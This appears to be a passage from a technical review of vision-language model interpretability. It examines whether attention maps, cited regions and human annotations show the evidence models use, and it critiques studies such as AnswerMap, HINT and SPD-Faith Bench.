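Liu and colleagues looked for those other causes by comparing, layer by layer, attention to the evidence boxes in Visual-CoT with attention to the rest of the image. They did this separately for questions that a model answered correctly and questions it answered wrongly. In both groups, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to other patches. Liu and colleagues call this pattern in the wrong answers "seeing but not believing".

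Their examples include several kinds of error. In one, a model connects the brand name Logitech with the words "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text. In another, the model says it cannot answer, although its attention is on the evidence. The prompt told the models to reply this way if the image contained nothing relevant, so some of these errors may come from caution more than from a failure to read.

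Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model would answer better if its own attention were made visible in the picture. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model once and average the attention maps from the tenth of its layers that best pick out evidence.
2. Replace any patch that has more than ten times the attention of each of its neighbours with the neighbours' average. This removes isolated peaks, which attention sinks can produce.
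3. Blur the map so that it has no hard edges.
4. Darken the picture where the map is low, and ask the question again.

With $e$ as the map's value at a pixel and $I$ as the pixel's brightness, the new brightness is

$$\hat{I} = (\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e)\, I$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a place with no attention keeps half its brightness. In their test of the method's parts, removing the blurring lowered exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, from 73.4% to 68.3%.

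| Model | Source of the attention map | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Itself | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
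| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The average gain was 5.67 points. The four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models ran out of memory when the researchers tried to extract their attention, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL 7B instead. The gains for these four models, which include the largest gain of 11.1 points, show that a model can benefit from another model's map, but they are not evidence of where the four models attended. The four models that used their own maps still gained about 5.5 points on average.

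Darkening the background does not make any letter larger, so poor resolution cannot easily explain these gains. They suggest that a model can attend to legible evidence and still fail to use it.

Liu and colleagues changed the prompt along with the picture, which complicates this conclusion. They told the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. All four datasets contain questions about text in images, and the reference answers are mostly words copied from the image, so this instruction could raise the exact-match score by itself. A different instruction, to focus on the most relevant visual evidence, changed the score by less than a point in either direction. This makes a large effect of prompting less likely, but it doesn't test the instruction to copy words. Darkening the pictures while keeping the original prompt would separate the effect of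 the picture from that of the prompt.

These results cover only text, so they do not show whether highlighting would help with questions that have no text to copy, such as whether one object is behind another.

### Links between patches in right and wrong answers

*Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 100 correctly answered and 100 wrongly answered questions from POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. For each layer, the researchers counted the strong links between image patches, defined as cases where one patch gives another at least 10% of its attention, averaged over heads. For right answers, 13.1% of these links had at least one end in the region of the object in question, compared with 4.2% for wrong answers.

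Xi and colleagues measured attention between parts of the image, which does not show how much the answer attended to the object. Their result therefore need not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, although it appears to. A model could exchange little information among the patches showing a dog and still attend strongly to the dog when it answers.

Xi and colleagues also did not adjust for the size of the object. A larger region touches more links because it contains more patches. If links fell at random, a region covering a fraction $p$ of the patches would touch a fraction $1-(1-p)^2$ of the links. An object covering 2.1% of the image would then touch 4.2% of the links, and one covering 6.8% would touch 13.1%. The whole difference could therefore arise if the models failed mostly on small objects, as the TextVQA results suggest. Dividing by the expected share,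 as the attention ratio does, would show whether any difference remains.

POPE also asks about objects that are not in the picture. These questions have no matching region, and Xi and colleagues do not say how they handled them. If such questions were more common among the wrong answers, that alone could lower the average.

### Sharp attention maps and right answers

People often take a sharply focused attention map as a sign that the model has found the relevant evidence. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharpness predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same project and reports the same main results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

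They measured sharpness in two ways. The first is the entropy of the map, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. The second is the number of separate clusters formed by the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention, with a single cluster counting as perfectly focused.

The pooled data covered 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE, 1,000 on counting, 1,000 on spatial relations and 90 open-ended ones. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy.

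Neither measure takes account of where the attention falls. In the nine-patch kitchen example, the attention sink is a corner patch of bare wall that holds 30% of the attention. It would form the only cluster, so the map would get the best possible score for focus. Mann and colleagues conclude that a model can err while attending to the right region, but their sharpness measures do not test this because they never compare the map with a region.

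Pooling can also hide relationships that hold within one model or task. In PaliGemma, a combination of attention features explained up to 8% of the variance in correctness (a correlation of about 0.28). In the other two models, it explained less than 1%.

The models needed at least some of what they attended to, even though the shape of the attention map did not indicate whether they had used it well. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. Masking 30% of an image at random would also lower accuracy somewhat, so only part of the loss may be due to the choice of patches.

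A more flexible analysis, using a classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model, predicted correctness better. Its AUROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.725. A simple classifier on the model's hidden state, the vector it computes for a token at a given layer, reached 0.956. The hidden state therefore contained much more information about correctness than the attention weights did.

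### Why the results can all be true

These studies ask different things of attention, and they read it from different places.

| Study | Attention measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | From the answer to the image | Evidence against equally large boxes | Above average for right and wrong answers |
| Liu and colleagues | From the answer to the image | Evidence against the rest of the image | Higher on the evidence for right and wrong answers |
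| Xi and colleagues | Between patches of the image | Right answers against wrong ones | 13.1% and 4.2% of links touch the object |
| Mann and colleagues | From the answer to the image | Sharpness against correctness, question by question | Correlation of 0.001 |

Attention can be above chance for both right and wrong answers, differ between them on average, and still be a poor guide to whether any single answer is right. Suppose the attention ratio averages 2.3 for right answers and 2.0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Both averages are well above 1, and with 2,000 questions in each group, the difference between them would easily pass a significance test. But if the ratios follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the ratio were unrelated to correctness.

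But this overlap does not explain the result for sharpness. In the example, the ratio and correctness would have a correlation of about 0.15, far outside Mann and colleagues' interval. The more likely reason their correlation was near zero is that they measured how concentrated attention is, not where it falls.

All four results are therefore compatible with the claim that the model attended to the right place, as long as this means that it attended there more than to an average place. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not establish the stronger claim that attention to the evidence is the same for right and wrong answers, because neither group reports the size of the difference with a statistical test.

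### Heatmaps computed from the answer

Attention weights show where a model took information from, but not whether that information changed the answer. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, instead searched for the region on which the answer depends. They start from the model's own answer, right or wrong, and look for a region $R$ that solves

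$$\min_R \; f(I_{\text{without } R}) - f(I_{\text{only } R}) + g(R)$$

Here $f$ measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Blurring $R$ should make that answer improbable, and blurring everything except $R$ should make it probable again. The penalty $g$ keeps the region small and smooth. The method finds the region by adjusting a mask over the image step by step.

A long answer contains many words that the model could guess from the preceding words. In "the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", the words "was" and "by" are nearly as probable with a blurred image as with a sharp one, and so are "da" and "Vinci" after "Leonardo". Xing and colleagues therefore compute $f$ only from the words whose probability drops when they blur the image.

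The resulting maps identify influential regions better than Grad-CAM. On CV-Bench, a set of questions that depend on visual detail, they scored 0.965 for restoring LLaVA-1.5's answer from the highlighted parts, compared with 0.587 for Grad-CAM. The difference is partly because the method optimises almost the same quantity that the score measures.

On counting questions, Xing and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 counting the right objects correctly, miscounting the right objects, miscounting because it relied on the wrong region, and getting the right number from an irrelevant region. The miscount of the right objects is stronger evidence than an attention map would give, because the region demonstrably drove the wrong answer. The model used the objects, so the error can't come from failing to find them or from ignoring the image completely.

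Right answers from irrelevant regions also affect the comparison between right and wrong answers, because they lower the average agreement of the "right" group. If a model often guesses correctly, its maps for right and wrong answers can be similar even when attention to the evidence helps on the questions where it does not guess.

### Attention that fades during reasoning

The attention maps discussed so far were taken as the model produced its answer. Some models first write hundreds of words of reasoning, so by the time they answer, their attention is split between the image and that text. Raghu and Pandev tracked attention through the reasoning of two Qwen3-VL models and GLM-4.6V-Flash, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (pictures designed to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions, many of them scientific). Two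 annotators drew boxes around everything in each picture that a person would need to answer the question.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, attention to the evidence fell by more than half between the first word of reasoning and the last word of the answer. The largest drop was 91%, for GLM on HallusionBench.

Part of this drop occurs because the growing text leaves less attention for the image. The share of the remaining image attention that fell on the evidence rose on average in both Qwen models, but showed no consistent change in GLM.

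Raghu and Pandev found that, by the end of the answer, the models gave less attention to the image when they were wrong than when they were right. This was true in all nine combinations, and the difference was significant in seven. The difference was usually largest during the reasoning, so a map taken only at the answer would usually understate it.

On HallusionBench, and for GLM on MMMU-Pro, right answers had more image attention over the whole reasoning than wrong ones, by 0.51 to 1.05 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a right answer would have more image attention than a wrong one about 64 to 77% of the time, which makes image attention a useful but far from reliable signal.

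The pattern was different on MathVista. When the models got a question wrong, they attended to the image more at the start of their reasoning and less later on than when they got one right, so the differences cancelled out overall. A model may no longer need to look at a triangle once it has copied the lengths into its text, while a question about a map or an X-ray may require it to return to the image several times.

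Raghu and Pandev tested this by rejecting the confident answers produced with the least attention to the image. For GLM, this lowered the error rate among the remaining answers by 1.9 points on MMMU-Pro but raised it by 1.9 points on MathVista. A rule based on image attention therefore has to account for the task.

Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that none of this shows that fading attention causes the errors. Harder questions may produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. They controlled for length when they modelled how confidence and image attention jointly relate to correctness. But a causal test would need to restore attention to the image partway through the reasoning and check whether the answer improved.

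### Rival explanations and how to test them

Poor resolution is a good explanation for errors in TextVQA when the answer occupies a small part of the image, but it explains the gains from darkening the background less well. There are at least three other possible explanations for why a model attends to the right region and still answers wrongly.

The model may answer from **language priors**, meaning what is common in text, whatever the picture shows. Liu and colleagues suggest this for the Logitech example. Raghu and Pandev describe another case, in which GLM compared maps. It answered correctly on a genuine map, but on an altered one it kept to what it had learned about geography, with almost the same confidence (90% and 87%).

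Researchers can estimate how common such answers could be by blurring the image. Xing and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 kept at least 70% of its original answer's probability on 25% of the questions in MMVP, a benchmark of visually confusable pictures, when the image was fully blurred. For Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, the figure was only 3%. Both figures include right and wrong answers, and results vary a good deal between benchmarks, with LLaVA-1.5 at 8.9% and 7.5% on the other two.

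The model may extract the right content from the image and then fail to combine it with the question or with what it knows. In one baseline tested by Liu and colleagues, the model writes down the relevant details of the image before it answers. This raised exact match by about 3.6 points on average without changing the image. Writing the description also gives the model a second chance to extract information from the image, so the gain does not come only from better use of what it had already extracted.

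The hidden-state classifier in Mann and colleagues' study also fits this explanation, since it distinguishes right from wrong answers so well. But the hidden state could indicate that an answer is probably wrong without containing the right answer. A classifier that recovered "ten past four" from the hidden state while the model wrote "ten past nine" would be much stronger evidence.

A token can receive a high attention weight and still contribute little information, as attention sinks do. To test how much attention weights matter, Xi and colleagues replaced them with random noise in 30% of the heads in nearly every layer of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Accuracy on POPE rose from 86.5% to 87.5%, and results on six other benchmarks stayed within about a point of the originals or slightly above them.

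However, Xi and colleagues selected the heads and layers where replacement did the least harm. When they replaced every head in the last seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision, its average score on 20 benchmarks dropped from 66.8% to 30.1%. Replacing early layers of LLaVA-1.5 also hurt its performance. They did not check whether the heads they could safely replace were the ones that attend to evidence. Only a small share of heads tracks the relevant region, so most of those heads may not have been replaced, or other heads may have compensated for those that were.

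Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one thing in a case where the model attended to the evidence but answered incorrectly.

| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor resolution | Enlarge the evidence | The answer becomes right |
| Language priors | Blur the whole image | The same wrong answer remains |
| Failed integration | Ask only what the evidence shows | The reply is right, but the original question still fails |
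| Attention carries little content | Block attention from the text to the evidence | The same wrong answer remains |

Some of these tests need a control. An enlarged crop also points to the evidence, so it should be compared with an image that marks the evidence without enlarging it. If a model gives the same answer when its attention to the evidence is blocked, it may be relying on language priors or on information about the evidence that had already moved to other tokens. Blurring the image distinguishes these explanations because it removes the information from every token.

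In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) applied a similar sequence of tests to questions that require outside knowledge, such as where a photographed insect is native to. To exclude answers based on language priors, they first removed every question that any of their four models could answer when shown a blank white image.

They then checked whether the model recognised the subject. It had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included. A right answer then means the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. They tested image quality separately, by degrading pictures whose subjects the model had recognised until it no longer recognised them.

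Two of their examples would probably look alike on an attention map. One model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. Another correctly confirmed that an insect was a pale tussock moth, but answered that it was native to the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia. A map centred on the palace or the moth would count as attention on the right region in both cases, although the first model misidentified the building and the second made its error after identifying the moth.

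Both kinds of failure occurred in all four models. Vo and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the type of failure before the model began to answer. The hidden states of visual tokens best predicted whether the model would recognise the subject, while those at the end of the prompt were better for predicting whether the answer would be right. With any of these signals, the classifiers had difficulty distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it had stored but could not retrieve.

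Vo and colleagues did not compare attention with the location of the subject, and the studies that did compare them did not run this sequence of tests, so the share of "right region, wrong answer" cases that each explanation accounts for is unknown. These shares probably differ between a low-resolution model reading a distant sign and a newer model reasoning at length about a diagram.

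## Comparisons with the regions a model cites itself

An annotated box can miss the evidence a model used, such as the winter coats in the question about the season. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model to cite the region containing its evidence and comparing its attention with that region. But the model may cite the wrong region, or cite the right one without having used it.

### Points, boxes and named objects

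A model can cite the kitchen clock by giving the coordinates of a point on it, drawing a box around it, or mentioning "the clock on the wall" in its written reasoning.

When a model cites a point, researchers check how the attention-map cell containing it ranks among the others. A cited box covers several cells, and they can score it like an annotated box, by attention share or AUROC. A named object has no coordinates, so it must first be located in the image. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* does this with Grounding DINO, a separate model that draws boxes around objects described in text, and averages the attention over all the words in that step of the reasoning. If Grounding DINO boxes the wrong object, the vision-language model gets a low score for the detector's mistake. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) removes the need for a detector at this stage by training Gemma 3 4B to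 write points or boxes into its reasoning.

Most models point by writing coordinates as text. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that points by attention instead. A special token attends to the visual tokens and selects one, and two more tokens narrow down the location. This attention matches the cited point by construction, so a meaningful comparison would have to use attention from elsewhere in the model.

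### Scoring maps at the cited point

*AnswerMap* asked Qwen3-VL-4B for the centre point of the described object in 800 examples from RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects in them. It then read the value of several kinds of map at the point the model cited. For AUROC, it counted the cell containing that point as the only evidence patch.

One of these maps is the researchers' own, and they build it from the model's answers instead of its internals. They cut the photograph into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, show the model each strip alone, and ask whether the described object is present. They record the probability $p$ of "yes" as opposed to "no". The cell where horizontal strip $i$ crosses vertical strip $j$ gets the value

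$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 for the horizontal strip that contains the clock and 0.8 for the vertical one. The cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. A cell in the same horizontal strip but in a vertical strip with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.09. Sixteen questions, one per strip, fill all 64 cells.

If the kitchen has a second clock lower down on the left, the map produced by this shortcut also wrongly highlights the two empty places where one clock's strips cross the other's. The strips also have to be wide enough for the model to recognise what they contain. On a subset of the examples, NSS fell from 1.46 with six strips in each direction to 0.22 with 40.

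The comparison includes two methods not described above. Occlusion greys out one cell of the full photograph at a time and records how the model's output changes. A token activation map shows how strongly each visual token favours a generated word. The last column of the table shows the correlation, across examples, between the average position of each map's values and the cited point.

| Map | AUROC | NSS | Correlation of locations |
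|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 0.824 | 1.36 | 0.665 |
| Token activation | 0.693 | 0.77 | 0.446 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.656 | 0.33 | 0.706 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 1.04 | 0.504 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | −0.15 | −0.036 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | −0.16 | 0.120 |
| Attention, "best" layer (15) | 0.380 | −0.22 | 0.224 |
| Random map | 0.486 | −0.05 | 0.048 |

The strip map had the highest AUROC and NSS. A version that multiplies a grid of three strips each way by a grid of five, again with 16 questions, reached an AUROC of 0.853. Gradient-weighted relevance did slightly better than the eight-strip map on the correlation of locations.

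Attention did worse than chance, but the result does not show that every layer is below chance. The researchers chose layer 15 as the best after testing all 36 layers on 200 of the examples, yet its AUROC and NSS are lower than the last layer's. They probably ranked the layers by the correlation of locations, the only score in the table on which layer 15 does best, so some other layer may have an AUROC well above 0.380.

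The strip map also has an advantage unrelated to how well it explains an answer. Both the map and the cited point come from asking the model about the described object, so they will agree whenever the model recognises that object consistently. The map combines 16 answers, one for each small picture, and does not trace how the model processed the whole photograph.

### Can attention sinks explain the low score?

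The researchers attribute attention's low score to attention sinks. As evidence, they show that the attention map's average position hardly moved when the cited point moved. That average position was also slightly farther from the cited point than the center of the image was (0.193 versus 0.189 of the image's diagonal).

Sinks explain the average position well, because a few cells with very high values can determine it, but they explain the AUROC less well. An AUROC of 0.38 means that about 62% of the other cells, or roughly 118 on a grid of 192, received more attention than the cited one. Five sinks would lower the AUROC by less than 0.03. In layer 15, the described object must usually have received less attention than most of the picture. Attention's general bias toward the border of the image could contribute to this.

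The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are another reason to doubt this explanation. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* found that this model's attention also peaks strongly in one corner, yet attention at its best layer had an AUROC of 0.634 on the same test. A strong sink is therefore compatible with a score above chance. Removing the sinks and scoring the maps again would test the explanation directly, but the researchers did not do this.

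### Deleting the highlighted region

In a second test, *AnswerMap* checked whether answers depended on the regions that each map highlighted. It took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, greyed out the eight cells of an 8 by 8 grid where a map was highest (an eighth of the picture), and asked the questions again. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA |
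|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The researchers conclude that attention fails this test, but their results support this on GQA and not on TextVQA. On GQA, deleting the most attended cells changed no more answers than deleting random ones. On TextVQA, it changed more than twice as many, so the attention map contained some information about which cells mattered. The map would probably score higher without the sinks, which can fill several of the eight cells with background.

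The strip map's lead over occlusion almost disappears on other models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and InternVL3.5-8B, the two methods' rates on TextVQA differ by less than one percentage point. The strip map's main advantage on these models is that it needs only 16 questions, compared with 65 for occlusion.

A changed answer is also imperfect evidence that the model depended on the deleted region. The researchers found the questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly with the whole image deleted. Deleting only the strip map's region still changed 22.0% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. An image with its most relevant part missing apparently misled the model.

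### Why attention does better against annotated boxes

An AUROC of 0.38 does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, whose selected layers reached 0.79 to 0.85 against annotated boxes, since the two studies measured different things.

| | Annotated boxes | Cited points |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | The tenth with the highest AUROC on 100 examples | One, probably chosen by correlation of locations |
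| Task | Reading text in an image | Finding a described object |
| Attention comes from | The position where the answer begins | A position that needs no generated answer |
| Target | Every patch that overlaps the box | The one cell that contains the point |
| Models | LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |

The choice of layers has the clearest support. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the layers could move a model's AUROC by more than 0.25. Layer 15 may also be a poor choice for Qwen3-VL, because Raghu and Pandev found that the best evidence layers in two models of that family were among the six lowest layers.

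The choice of heads could matter as much, since Kang and colleagues located most of the described objects in a similar dataset, RefCOCO, using only three selected heads. *AnswerMap* tested a version of their method that picks heads separately for each photograph, and it did no better than noise. The paper did not test the original method, which picks the heads once, using a calibration set.

Changing the model also has a large effect. The AUROC was 0.25 higher for Qwen3-VL-8B than for Qwen3-VL-4B, measured at each model's best layer.

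Relative to a random deletion, deleting the most attended cells did more damage on TextVQA than on GQA, which suggests that attention maps are more informative when the model has to read. This evidence about the effect of the task is indirect, because deletion measures how much the answer depends on the attended cells, not how well they agree with a region.

Whether attention is scored against cited points or annotated regions probably explains little of the gap. Qwen3-VL-4B's points fell inside the annotated region for 94.5% of the RefCOCOg descriptions, so testing attention against its points is nearly the same as testing it against the annotations. Scoring only one cell might still matter if attention is stronger at an object's edges than at its centre. Neither study varied the position from which it measured attention. To separate all these effects, researchers would have to score the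 same attention maps against both cited points and annotated boxes.

### Cited boxes and correct answers

In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is more likely to answer correctly when it cites the right region. They asked 12 models 994 questions about photographs and had each model answer first and then draw a box around its evidence. They judged the boxes by the same overlap rule that Kang and colleagues used for RefCOCO.

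Consistency here is the share of questions where a model got both the answer and the box right, among those where it got at least one right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest consistency, 56.8%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered slightly more questions correctly (75.7% against 73.1%), but its consistency was only 15.8%, because it rarely drew the right box.

A low consistency score can simply mean that a model is bad at drawing boxes. To find out whether right boxes go with right answers, we can work backwards from the published scores. If $A$ is the share of right answers, $G$ the share of right boxes and $C$ the consistency, the share of questions with both right is

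$$b = \frac{C\,(A + G)}{1 + C}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gives the following accuracies.

| Type of question | Answers right when the box is right | Answers right when the box is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 71% | 35% |
| Give an attribute, such as colour | 75% | 69% |
| Judge whether a statement is true | 87% | 89% |

A correct box was a useful sign of a correct answer for questions about what an object is. It made little difference for questions about attributes, and none for true-or-false judgements. A model can often judge a true-or-false statement correctly without finding anything in the image, since a guess is right about half the time if true and false statements are equally common.

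The accuracy of the box also depends on whether the model draws it before or after answering. Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew the right box for 39.6% of questions when it answered first and 75.4% when it drew the box first. A model that draws a wrong box after answering may therefore still be able to find the evidence. But when this model drew the box first, its answer accuracy fell to 9.6%. Wu and colleagues observe that some models do not follow the output instructions when the box comes first, so the drop may have little to do with vision.

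Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, traced which attention heads affect the output when LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 locate an object and when they classify it. The two tasks share some early processing but depend on largely different heads. This may explain the weak link between box and answer, since a model could box the clock correctly with one set of heads and misidentify it with another.

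### Attention during written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, its attention can be compared with the regions it mentions at each step, because attention should move as the model turns from one object to the next. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, of which people solve about 80% and the best models fewer than half. For words like "option A" or "shape", it measured the share of image attention on the region each one refers to. This share averaged 18% over a sample of 20 puzzles, or 21% after correcting for attention that does not depend on the question.

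Sinha and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is poorly grounded in the picture, but they do not report the size of the region alongside its share, which makes the share hard to interpret. For option A, 18% is nearly twice an even share if the option takes up a tenth of the picture, but less than an even share if it takes up a quarter.

The second measurement has a better baseline, because it compares the answer options within each puzzle. On the 87 puzzles the model solved, the right option received 24% of the attention and the wrong options 16% on average. On the 113 it failed, the option it chose received 18% and the right one 17%. Attention to the right option correlated with solving the puzzle (0.34). Contrary to this pattern, accuracy was only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the right option, compared with 43.5% across all 200.

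These option scores come from the last layer and are averaged over all heads, which can hide heads that follow the reasoning. In *Gaze Heads*, Qwen3-VL-8B described a photograph of a desk in about 300 tokens. The selected heads attended to the lower left while the text described the notebooks and pen there, then to the upper right when it described the plant. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found something similar in heads chosen for their effect on the model's output. One group attended mostly to the patches of the object being described. Another attended to the words about the previous object, which the model needs to avoid describing the same object twice. Heads in this second group would be expected to attend little to the image.

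*Look Where You Say You're Looking* reports a much higher share than Mind's Eye. Before the study's attention training, one layer of a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B put 61% of its image attention on the regions named in the reasoning. But those regions apparently covered about half of the image, so 61% is only slightly more than evenly spread attention would give. Relative to the size of the regions, the 18% in Mind's Eye could be the stronger result.

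### Right region, wrong description

Even when a model's attention follows its reasoning, the reasoning can misdescribe the region. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs. They differ by up to five changes per pair, in which an object was recoloured, removed or moved, and people checked the results. A model has to compare the two photographs to find the changes, so knowing what such scenes usually look like helps little.

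Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the model barely attends to the changed region and appears to guess. In the other, it attends to the right region but describes the wrong change. They give examples of both but do not report how often each occurs, so the second may be rare.

They also point out that GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models, scored 92.5% for the number of differences it reported, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. They call this "seeing but lying". However, the first score depends only on the number reported and gives partial credit for close answers. A model that answers "four" when there are five differences gets 80%, even if it has located none of them.

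The second score also has a problem. It is meant to measure how faithful the reasoning is, but it uses GPT-4o to judge whether the descriptions are true. If a model internally represents a red chair as blue and writes "the chair is blue", the description loses points for being false, even though it reflects what the model computed and could therefore be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

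Attention, citation and annotation can agree or disagree in five ways. The table gives an example of each for the question about the kitchen clock.

| What agrees | Example | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All are on the clock | The model read the clock, or guessed the time and located the clock separately | Delete the clock and ask again |
| Attention and citation | Both are on the oven's display, the annotated box is on the clock | The model used other good evidence, or the wrong object | See whether the display also shows the time |
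| Attention and annotation | Both are on the clock, the cited point is on the fruit bowl | The model is bad at giving locations, or different heads produced the citation | Ask for a box or a name instead of a point |
| Citation and annotation | Both are on the clock, attention is on a bare corner | The map shows a sink or the wrong layer, head or word, or the information had already moved to other tokens | Remove sinks and try other layers and a gradient method |
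| None | Corner, fruit bowl and clock | Any combination of the above | Check the map and the citation separately |

The third pattern can occur in models that point badly. Lingshu-7B, a medical model tested in *AnswerMap*, gave unusable coordinates for 30% of the RefCOCOg descriptions, and its points fell in the right region only 46.7% of the time. The average position of its strip map was right 57.7% of the time, so the model recognised some objects it could not point to.

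The first two patterns are the easiest to over-interpret. A match between attention and citation does not show that the answer depended on the region. Even when a model includes images in its reasoning, its answer may not depend on them. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that models that reason this way largely ignore the images.

A model's answer can depend on a particular part of the picture and still be wrong. *AnswerMap* examined cases in which a model wrongly claimed that an object was in a photograph. Deleting the region where the strip map was highest changed 69.5% of these false claims, compared with 11.2% for a random region.

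## Training models to attend to the evidence

A model may attend more to the evidence on questions it answers correctly because that attention helps, or because easy questions tend to have evidence that is easy to find. Researchers can separate these possibilities by training a model with a penalty for attending outside the reference regions, checking that its attention then agrees more with those regions, and seeing whether its answers improve. But the answers may also improve because any extra training changes how much the model relies on common answers.

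### Human-like maps as a training target

The VQA-HAT maps, which people made by sharpening blurred photographs, cover only about a tenth of the questions in the first VQA dataset. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (Qiao, Dong and Xu, 2017) trained a network to produce similar maps for any question. Its maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with people's maps, higher than the 0.623 between one person's map and another's. Its training minimised squared error, which favours the average of the maps people would make, and an average is usually closer to each person's map than another person's map is. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean the network located evidence better than people do.

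Qiao and colleagues then generated a map for every question in the newer VQA v2 dataset and trained an attention model with a penalty for departing from these maps. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% with one attention map per question, and from 61.84% to 61.99% with two. They conclude that human-like attention helps, but they report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

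The penalty also applied only indirectly to the attention that the answer depends on. The answering model weights the image with its own attention maps, but the penalty compares the target with a refined map, which a small recurrent network makes by combining those maps. This recurrent step can add much of the resemblance by itself. In the map-producing network, which uses the same step, the correlation with human attention was 0.656 with the step and 0.406 when two maps were simply averaged instead. The answering model could therefore reduce the penalty without greatly changing how it attends to the image.

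### HINT and its ranking loss

Even when a model attends to the right place, its later layers can fail to use what is there, and the model can answer from language priors instead. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) therefore used Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) to train the model's gradients, which also depend on the later layers.

They used the version of UpDown that attends to boxes proposed by an object detector. The importance of box $r$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the box's features $P^r_i$:

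$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

The human importance of a box comes from VQA-HAT. It is the average human attention inside the box, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. The two kinds of importance have different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings. With $S$ as the set of box pairs that the model and people rank in opposite orders, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

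where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. Suppose people uncovered the kitchen clock and ignored the fruit bowl, but the model's importance is 0.2 for the clock and 0.5 for the bowl. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and it stops contributing once the clock ranks higher.

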